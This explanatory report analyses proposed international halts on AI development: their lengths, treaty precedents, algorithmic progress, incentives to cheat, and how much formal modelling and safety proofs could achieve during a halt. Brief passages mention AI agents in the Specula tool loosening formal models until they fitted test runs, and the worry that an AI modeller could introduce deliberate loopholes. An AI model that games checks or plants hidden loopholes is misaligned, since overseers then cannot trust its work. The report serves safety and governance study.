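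But companies could still choose an existing unrestricted agent if it did more work for the same money. States that wanted gates would have to require them separately. They could do this more easily for synthesisers and grid equipment, which have few manufacturers, than for every computer that can run an agent. Omohundro similarly notes that governments can regulate a trillion-dollar data centre, but an AI system that runs on a phone may be powerful enough to do harm.

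A halt would also give researchers a more stable system to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, and a limit on message length based on their results might be too high for a later model. During a halt, researchers could repeat the experiments with higher stakes and test length limits on the models people were using. The results could still go out of date, because the AI in the study succeeded partly by using instructions that earlier research had found especially persuasive, and people could keep finding better instructions for old models during a halt.

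## How long a halt states might accept

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt to AI development, so the proposed lengths come from researchers, campaigners and company leaders. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt. More recent proposals range from a year or two to several decades.

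### The proposals

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

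The draft mainly restricts training, the computation in which a model learns from data, because its size is easy to measure. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would be below what companies were already using in 2025.

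*A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a set of national laws and institutions. ControlAI expects these to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years if governments carry them out correctly. The twenty years is not the term of a treaty. International institutions would follow in a second phase. Formal world models would fit best into the third phase, which covers the science of controllable AI and includes "safe-by-design AI engineering".

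The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement sets no length for a halt. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*, it calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. A working gatekeeper might help persuade scientists, but regardless of what engineers had proved, the public could still keep the prohibition in place.

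Two other proposals are for slowdowns rather than halts, because developers would go on making AI more capable. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, but Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group as wanting companies in several countries to scale up "slowly and safely" under a verified agreement. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, world output could double every year during the slowdown.

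Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow development enough to gain an extra year or two, through outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between states.

| Proposal | Length | What would end it | What stays permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Unlimited, perhaps decades | Years of success on safety problems, expert agreement on methods, controls on misuse, a monitored global project | Existing models, smaller training runs, AI for specific applications |
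| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years without superintelligence | A stable oversight system and a science of controllable AI | Licensed AI below superhuman general ability |
| October 2025 statement | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Any AI short of superintelligence |
| *AI 2040* | About 10 years | The planned arrival of superintelligence in 2040 | More capable AI, developed slowly and openly |

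### What researchers could still do under MIRI's draft

People could keep using existing models, such as the current versions of ChatGPT, which Scher and colleagues give as an example. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them, so banning their use would not have been feasible. The draft instead limits further training of old models to 10^23 operations. A team building world models during the halt could therefore use the AI that existed when the halt began, with modest adaptations.

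This permission rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could do little to advance AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can largely automate AI development, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so negotiators might now want to restrict the most capable ones, which are also the most useful for writing proofs.

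The draft's article on research permits and encourages work on specific applications "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities", such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. The article does not name mathematics or formal modelling, but its wording would almost certainly allow a library of physical models or a better proof checker. It would probably also allow an AI system trained only to search for proofs, although any training above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list.

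The difficult case is training a general language model to be better at mathematics. Methods that improve its proofs may also improve its programming and planning, and the treaty exists to prevent such general gains. A technical body would decide whether to allow the training, and either the United States or China could veto its decision. The body could also authorise exceptions above 10^24 operations, and the draft suggests them for medical technology and self-driving cars. Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI would want mathematics added to that list before anyone signed.

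States might also want a clearer rule about older kinds of AI. Scher and colleagues leave open the possibility of restricting rule-based AI if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Automated theorem provers come from that tradition, though nothing suggests they are likely to do so.

### How much of the time is guaranteed

MIRI's draft treaty has unlimited duration, but a state may leave after 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or disable them under supervision, and other states could use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. MIRI admits that such threats don't always work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Engineers who began a ten-year modelling project when the halt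 began could therefore count on it lasting only one more year at any point.

In comments on *New report*, one participant responded to the complaint that the draft treaty has no exit plan. They suggested that the governing body could decide to end the halt once people started producing credible safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe. Proofs about a gatekeeper could form part of such a case, so progress on formal world models could shorten the halt. States find it easier to agree to an end date than to a condition for ending the halt, but the date may arrive before the work is finished. If the treaty sets a condition instead, states have to agree that it has been met, and under the draft either of the two leading powers could refuse.

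How long a halt could last also depends on how many countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years. If these rough guesses are right, a bilateral agreement could support a halt of about two years, and anything much longer would need nearly every country with advanced chips to take part.

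MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using a short pause to set up a stable, long-term moratorium, during which narrow AI could still help with problems in biology and medicine. States would then spend the short pause mostly on setting up inspections and chip registers, which would do little to help anyone write a world model.

### What governments have said and done

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In late September 2026, CBS News reported that he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and its reported terms include no limit on training.

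A few days earlier, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to hold talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first meeting was due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the talks are broader than that name suggests. Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, they cover benefits as well as risks, and the two governments also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

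By November the plans were more definite but no closer to a halt. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. Trump and Xi were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week and were expected to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent described the two countries as competitors that need to avoid misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about their differences.

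These steps resemble the early part of a path that MIRI proposes in its *Summary* of the draft treaty. On that path, the two countries would first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can verify. The new incident channel belongs to the middle of this sequence, but limits may not follow soon. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and the START treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

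Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and nothing either government has said since suggests that it exists now. ARIA reached a similar judgement in 2026 about the weaker agreement its programme had been meant to support.

Some companies have stopped work on their own, but their pauses have been short and bind nobody else. Axios reported that OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In September, after further incidents, it stopped training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The company itself decides when such a pause ends, and a competitor may use the time to catch up. Anthropic had already dropped a promise to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

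### Four precedents

States have accepted limits on dangerous technology before, for periods between three and thirty years.

| Precedent | In effect | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium (United States, Soviet Union, Britain) | November 1958 to September 1961, almost 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US funding pause on certain virus research | October 2014 to December 2017, just over 3 years | A review procedure replaced it |
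| New START (United States, Russia) | February 2011 to February 2026, 15 years | Its term ran out |
| INF Treaty (United States, Soviet Union, later Russia) | 1988 to 2019, about 31 years | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violations |

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for an AI halt, because three rival powers stopped testing a technology they were developing. Each announced its own pause, without a treaty. France did not take part and tested its first bomb in 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed, it began a large series of tests and within two months had exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. A state could similarly spend an AI halt collecting data and designing models, so that it was ready to start training the day the halt ended. Training would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear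 explosion in the atmosphere. Even the treaty that the three powers signed in 1963 left out underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect.

The American funding pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It is the only one of the four that ended because its sponsors had finished what they paused to do, which was to agree on a way to review such experiments. Supporters of formal world models would like an AI halt to end in roughly the same way. But the pause applied only to one government's money, so scientists with other funding or in other countries could continue, and the government let some affected projects resume early. A review procedure is also much easier to produce than a sound model of a hospital.

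New START imposed a limit rather than a halt, allowing each side up to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It was set to last ten years, and the parties could extend it once by up to five. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Each side kept enough weapons to deter the other throughout, whereas an AI halt would require states to give up progress that some of them believe could decide who is the leading power.

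The INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, was meant to last indefinitely. Both sides destroyed a whole class of weapons and accepted 13 years of inspections at former production sites. They could do this because they still had other missiles, and because inspectors could count the ones they destroyed. Inspectors could not count secret copies of software in the same way.

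The best precedent for a long agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Almost every country belongs to it, partly because members get access to civilian nuclear technology. MIRI's draft offers a similar incentive, since only members could own large clusters of AI chips. Yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues regard even one such failure as unacceptable in an AI treaty, because one superintelligence anywhere could endanger everyone.

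### Better algorithms

A limit of 10^24 operations gets weaker every year if researchers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. The estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who found that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If *g* is the yearly gain, then after *t* years a permitted run is worth

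10^24 × *g*^*t*

operations with the algorithms in use when the halt began. The table shows how much the range matters.

| Requirement halves every | Yearly gain | Gain after 2 years | Gain after 10 years | Years until a permitted run matches one 100 times larger today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3 times | 380 times | 7.8 |
| About 8 months | 3 times | 9 times | 59,000 times | 4.2 |
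| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 17 million times | 2.8 |

The ten-year figures assume that progress will continue at the same pace, which nobody has good evidence for. Researchers also disagree about how fast recent progress has been. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that most of the measured gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If so, progress would be slower under a treaty that permits only smaller training runs.

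The limits on unmonitored chips have the same problem. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in data centres, without monitoring. Those 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. If algorithms improve threefold each year, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years. After four years the limit would be a fifth of a chip, about the capacity of an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

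For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the computing used for leading models grows four to five times a year. Algorithms also improve threefold a year, so effective computing grows about 13.5 times a year. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away at that rate. If states freeze the size of training runs but let research continue, the same progress takes 5 × ln 13.5 / ln 3, or about 12 years. If they also slow algorithmic gains to 1.5 times a year, it takes about 32 years. A halt of twenty years therefore depends mainly on whether the research ban works.

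Enforcing the ban would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track, but tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of a secret discovery of that size.

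### Growing reasons to cheat

As the computing needed falls, a secret project becomes cheaper and easier to hide. It also becomes more valuable, because the other states have paused development for longer. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would stay hidden and succeed at under 10 per cent, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. One reader objected that China could gain from the agreement because it slowed the United States, even if a covert project failed. The objection applies to any state that is behind, and a low chance of success doesn't answer it, because the expected loss from being caught has to exceed the gain from the delay.

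Small chances of success add up across projects and years. If five states each ran a project with an independent 10 per cent chance of success over ten years, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 41 per cent. Over twenty years at the same yearly risk, it would be about 65 per cent. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may come to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

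Cheating might also begin below the level of the state. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy regulation to argue that domestic enforcement can fail. ControlAI's plan needs national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", and the essay casts doubt on whether a treaty can rely on that independence.

Some parts of a halt should get stronger with time. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that chips with secure built-in monitoring could take two to five years to develop. AI chips typically last only a few years, so monitored chips could replace most of the old stock within a decade. Researchers would find other careers, and some of their unpublished expertise would be lost. A halt might therefore be most fragile in its first few years, before the monitoring works, and again much later if algorithms keep improving.

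### Two, ten and twenty years

No government supports any of these lengths, but they have different kinds of support elsewhere.

A halt of two years has the most in its favor. It is close to what Amodei asked for, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with him that companies need to "pace the frontier". But both men were talking about a slowdown rather than a halt, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a slowdown. The test moratorium and the funding pause each lasted about three years, and the United States and China might manage a two-year halt without persuading everyone else first. They would probably try only after a serious accident or a sudden change in public opinion.

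A ten-year halt has little support beyond a few research groups. The *AI 2040* plan calls for a slowdown of about this length, which is less demanding than a full halt. Kokotajlo told Axios that the authors think the plan is worth recommending "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". New START shows that rivals will sign a ten-year treaty when they can verify the terms and keep what they already have. An AI treaty of that length would need monitoring technology that does not yet exist.

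Support for a twenty-year halt comes mainly from organisations that regard superintelligence as a threat to human survival, such as MIRI and ControlAI. The October 2025 statement sets no date, so its signatories may or may not agree. MIRI's researchers think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said it was unclear how much time safe development would need. MIRI's researchers would prefer an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders can end early. States would have to restrict research for a generation, and the first governments to sign could not bind their successors.

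## What could be modelled in two, ten or twenty years

A halt helps formal world models only if the work can be finished before the halt ends. The table compares what people achieved in the earlier cases and how long it took them.

| Case | What people modelled | What they proved | What they left out | Years | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 7,500 lines of C | The code does only what the specification allows | Hardware faults, timing, boot code | About 4, then 5 more for later proofs | 20, or 29 with the later proofs |
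| HACMS aircraft | Communication software and the isolation between programs | No memory errors, no unauthorised commands | Wind, jamming, stolen identities | 4.5 | Unpublished; cost US$18 million |
| ACAS X | Two aircraft with exactly known positions | No near collision if every instruction is safe | Sensor errors, disobedient pilots, several intruders | 6, from an intruder flying straight to one making its own decisions | Unpublished |
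| RSS for cars | Distances, speeds and braking | A car that keeps the rules causes no collision | Missed objects, lawbreaking drivers | 6, from a paper proof to a machine-checked one for movement along a lane | Unpublished |
| DNA synthesiser with a permitted list | Strings and signatures, in outline | Nothing yet | Whether a sequence is harmful | 3 to 5 (estimate) | 3 to 5.5 for the signature checker (estimate) |
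| Unpickable lock | Nothing published | Nothing | – | 2 since the bet | None known |
| Safeguarded AI, physical applications | Supply-chain processes | Nothing about a working system | Live operation | About 2 before ARIA changed course | Unpublished; £59 million for the whole programme |

Of the teams in the table, only the seL4 team has published how much labour its project took. The numbers in the table don't rise with the difficulty of the subject, because teams that took on harder subjects settled for proving less. Dividing the length of a halt by one of these numbers would therefore give a misleading estimate of how much could be modelled. It is more useful to ask which parts of the work took the most time and whether AI can now do them faster.

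### Five stages of work

Somebody has to build the model, the people affected have to agree on a specification, and a person or program has to find the proof. Engineers must then validate the model against reality, and operators must adopt the result. These stages overlap. The seL4 team, for example, was still correcting its specification while it wrote the proof.

| Stage | What takes the time | Can AI shorten it? |
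|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Understanding code, or measuring a physical system | Greatly for software, partly where the science is known, little where experiments are missing |
| Agreeing the specification | Deciding which risks are acceptable | It can write drafts and find gaps, but people still have to agree |
| Proving | Searching for invariants | Greatly |
| Validating the model | Waiting for rare conditions to occur | Only the analysis |
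| Adoption | Certification, training, replacing equipment | Slightly |

Suppose a project on an electricity grid needs two years for the model, one for the specification, two for the proof, three for validation and two for adoption, one after the other. If AI makes modelling and proving ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to 6.4. Even if AI did both instantly, the project would take six years.

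Proofs about physical systems are already becoming cheap. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on five models of physical systems, including a train with air brakes and the coolant of a nuclear power plant. The automatic methods of KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used in the work on cars, could prove none of them. GPT-5 proved all five, within eight runs and a budget of US$24. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant model.

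Another of the five models shows what such a proof leaves open. Wardens must keep the prey *x* and the predators *y* in a forest above set minimums. They can release animals only at unpredictable intervals, which may be very long. The populations change according to

*x*′ = *ax* − *bxy*,  *y*′ = *dxy* − *gy*

where *a*, *b*, *d* and *g* are positive constants. Both rates are zero when *x* = *g*/*d* and *y* = *a*/*b*. If neither population starts above that level, the wardens can top both up to it exactly, and nothing will change until their next visit. GPT-5 turned this idea into a proof that holds for any length of time. In a real forest, one hard winter would upset the balance, and nobody can release a third of a wolf.

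Specifications also require value judgements. Engineers can calculate how often a grid controller would cut off customers under each of two rules, but somebody has to decide whether fewer blackouts are worth higher bills. Ammann adds that we may only partly know the attitudes to risk of the people affected.

### Can AI build the models?

Andrew Dickson, the critic who objected to simulating human bodies, accepts that AI will help with proofs. But he expects decisive help with modelling to come only from superintelligence, if at all, and that would be too late. He argues that human experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and proof systems and are still far from the models that safety proofs would need, and that AI systems as good as those experts would only add more labour of the same kind.

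Ammann expects useful AI assistants for formal modelling soon, because the task resembles programming, where AI already helps a lot. She does not want AI to do the modelling alone, since it could introduce mistakes or deliberate loopholes.

The best evidence comes from software. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to write formal models of eleven real programs. The systems did well on a spinlock, a simple device that lets one process at a time use a resource, but badly on Etcd Raft, about 2,200 lines of code that keep several computers' records in agreement. In the best attempt at Etcd Raft, only 15 per cent of the code's actions matched the model without error. Most other attempts produced models that would not run properly.

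An early version of a tool called Specula made that best attempt. Ten months later, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) reported in *Specula* that they had used the tool on 48 systems of up to 95,000 lines. AI agents read the code, its documentation and past bug reports, then write a model and a list of invariants. They also make the program record what it does, and check that the model allows each recorded run. The process took 1.4 to 9.9 hours per system, while the researchers had spent months writing comparable models by hand. The tool found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, and developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 that the researchers reported.

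Some of this improvement came from a better procedure rather than better AI, and the two papers use different scores. But these differences cannot account for all of a change from months to hours.

Specula's models are still not good enough for a guarantee. When a model disagreed with a recorded run, the agents tended to loosen the model until it fitted. For example, a model of an election among computers will fit any recorded election if it lets every computer vote for anyone, but it will then also allow elections that the real program forbids. Specula catches many such repairs by checking whether the loosened model breaks an invariant. A worse problem for safety proofs is that a model can match every recorded run and still omit something the program does only rarely. Nobody has proved that these models include everything the real programs can do, so Specula can find bugs but cannot show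 that none remain.

The evidence on physical systems is thinner. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) gave language models 20 undergraduate problems about motion, described in ordinary English. With five attempts at each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a formal model that passed the researchers' check for 14 of them, compared with four for the older GPT-4o. The other six problems were too complicated for the checker, so some of o3's models for them may have been correct.

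The researchers' worked example shows how easily errors enter a formal model. A point covers half its route at one speed and the rest at two others, and the task is to find the average speed. Their first model allowed each part of the journey to last zero seconds, which made any average speed count as correct. After they fixed this, the model's answer still differed from the textbook's, because the textbook problem omitted the condition that the distance must be greater than zero. Writing the model formally exposed the missing assumption, as defenders of the approach say it should. But a modeller in a port or a hospital also has to find out which objects matter, which a textbook problem already states.

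Ammann gives an example of a simple physical model that works. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that models the soft rubber on the bat as three springs. The robot can beat most people, but nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error.

AI has also made progress in unfamiliar surroundings, though only in games. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that programs written by AI make attractive world models because people can inspect, rerun and verify them. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested agents on 25 abstract games whose rules the player has to discover. Each agent wrote a program that imitated the game, checked the program against everything the agent had seen, and used it to plan moves. GPT-5.4 solved 8 games completely and GPT-5.5 solved 15.

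Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of the same games, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026). At the highest setting, it succeeded even when it only had to keep written notes instead of a working program. This is a problem for advocates of formal models, because a capable agent may succeed without producing anything that people can audit. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

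This evidence favours Ammann on software. AI well short of superintelligence now writes useful formal models of large programs, and computer security is one of the threats that concern both her and Dickson. She is probably also right about assistants for physical systems whose science is known, but nobody has yet shown an assistant producing a sound model of a working grid. Nothing in these papers contradicts Dickson on systems whose science is missing.

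His argument from labour is weak, however. A thousand AI agents working day and night put in nearly nine million hours a year, so if models lacked only expert labour, expert-level AI could supply it. A better reason for doubt is that we lack the measurements needed to model how viruses enter cells, which would slow a superintelligence too.

### Why validation takes so long

AI can find better proofs, but estimating *g*, the chance that reality leaves the model, takes observation. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most

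3/*n* an hour

To show that a system fails no more than once in a million hours, testers need 3 million hours without a failure. That would take 342 years with one system, or 125 days with a thousand running at once. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic airliner failure in a billion hours, and showing that rate would take 342 years even with a thousand systems.

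In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Formal models can help because they let engineers count departures from the model instead of accidents. If at most one departure in a hundred causes harm, limiting departures to one per 10,000 hours keeps harm to at most one case per million hours. Showing that the limit is met takes only 30,000 hours of operation, which a hundred systems could log in under two weeks. However, the one-in-a-hundred figure needs separate evidence, and the instruments have to detect every departure.

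The calculation also assumes that conditions during the test resemble conditions after it. A thousand grid controllers tested for 125 days might all be tested without a winter, and a test in the summer of 2019 could easily have ended the week before the British blackout. The controllers would also share the same storms, so their hours would not be independent.

An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions that the test missed. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows this with AI-written models of small games. One model omitted a tie-break rule that decided 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. It passed its test whenever the rule did not happen to come up, which has a probability of

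(1 − *r*)^*N*

for a rule that decides a share *r* of random games and a test of *N* games. A test of 40 games would miss this rule 36 per cent of the time, and a test of 200 games less than 1 per cent. If the rule decided only one random game in 10,000, a test of 200 games would miss it 98 per cent of the time. A program that planned with the faulty model won about 40 per cent of its games against an equal opponent, instead of half.

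The AI systems translated the rules they were given into code, but did not work out the missing rule from records of play, even with more examples. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty model passed 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. These are toy games in a preprint by a single author, but the reasoning applies to any test by random sampling. It suggests that a few hours of testing against a skilled opponent can reveal more than years of ordinary operation, provided the opponent is as skilled as the eventual attacker.

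The third difficulty is that the systems change. If engineers update a thousand systems every month and each update could affect safety, each version collects only about 730,000 hours of operation. The lowest failure rate they can then demonstrate is about four per million hours, however many years they continue.

### What a halt would do to the pace

A halt would probably stop the AI models that write formal models and proofs from improving. The date of the halt would matter a great deal, because modellers who started with the AI of September 2025 would have had far weaker tools than those who started ten months later. A halt would also interrupt ARIA's plan to give AI companies its toolkit as training material so that their next models would be better at using it.

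Tools can still improve while the AI stays the same. In the tests on physical systems, GPT-5 proved two of the five models when it worked from a complete record of its failed attempts. It proved all five when the researchers had it summarise each failure before trying again. Better AI may matter more in other tasks, since in Rodionov's games a stronger AI often raised the score more than a change of procedure did.

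If frozen tools made modelling and proving only five times faster instead of ten, the grid project would take 6.8 years instead of 6.4, a loss of about five months. The loss would be larger for software, where modelling and proof are most of the work, and could be much larger in biology if future AI would have designed better experiments.

But a halt would also stop the systems behind the gatekeeper from becoming more capable. A more capable AI may push a grid into conditions that no validation test covered. Three successive versions of GPT-5 appear in Rodionov's two papers, which were published two months apart, and validation that takes three years cannot keep up with that pace. With a fixed set of AI models, test hours would accumulate, and red teams could use the same models as an attacker. A halt would therefore slow the stages that AI has already sped up, but give validation, the slowest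 stage, a better chance of finishing.

### Estimates by domain

Ammann lists as an open question how quickly the move from cybersecurity to other fields would happen. The entries below are rough judgements based on the cases and the arithmetic, not published forecasts. They assume that states fund several times as many specialists as now work on the subject and that existing AI models remain available.

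| Domain | Two years | Ten years | Twenty years | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software, such as firewalls and gatekeepers | Proofs for components of tens of thousands of lines, some in use | Proofs for most software that protects critical equipment | Proofs as a routine part of development | People can write specifications fast enough |
| DNA synthesisers | A proven forbidden list on a few new machines | Permitted and forbidden lists on most machines | Perhaps an entry test for a few families of virus | Governments require the checks |
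| Aircraft and cars | Proofs for more kinds of encounter | Proven fallbacks in limited areas | Proven fallbacks on most roads, with statistical tests of the sensors | Sensors rarely fail together |
| Electricity grids | A gatekeeper in simulation, advising operators | Control of parts of some grids | Routine control in many countries | Engineers have listed the failures that can coincide |
| Locks and tamper-resistant chips | A lock with a proof against listed attacks | Chips with proofs against listed attacks | Longer lists of attacks | Attackers find few methods outside the lists |
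| Hospitals and laboratories | Single devices, such as drug pumps | Single processes, such as dispensing | Perhaps one department | Wide limits on what staff may do still leave useful actions |
| General-purpose agents among people | Gates on a few dangerous actions | Gates on most of the dangerous actions that people have listed | More gates, but no useful sound model of how people react | Nobody finds a reliable way to limit what a message can make a person do |

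Two years is too short for formal world models to enter routine use in almost any physical domain, because certifying and replacing equipment alone usually takes longer. The exception is the list of forbidden DNA sequences, because DNA synthesis companies already screen orders.

The ten-year entry for grids could easily be wrong. It allows about seven years for the work and three for delays, and one large blackout caused by a combination of events that nobody had listed could force the engineers to revise the model. The entry for software is less likely to be wrong, though it depends on how fast people can write specifications as well as on AI. If a team needs four months to write a specification and AI needs a day to prove that the component meets it, a hundred teams can finish at most 300 components a year.

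Another ten years would help biology most, because researchers could run slow experiments on cells and viruses. The extra time would help least with AI agents that interact with people. Engineers working on a power grid know what they would measure if they had the time, but nobody has proposed a measurement that would prove a limit on what a stranger might do after reading a message.
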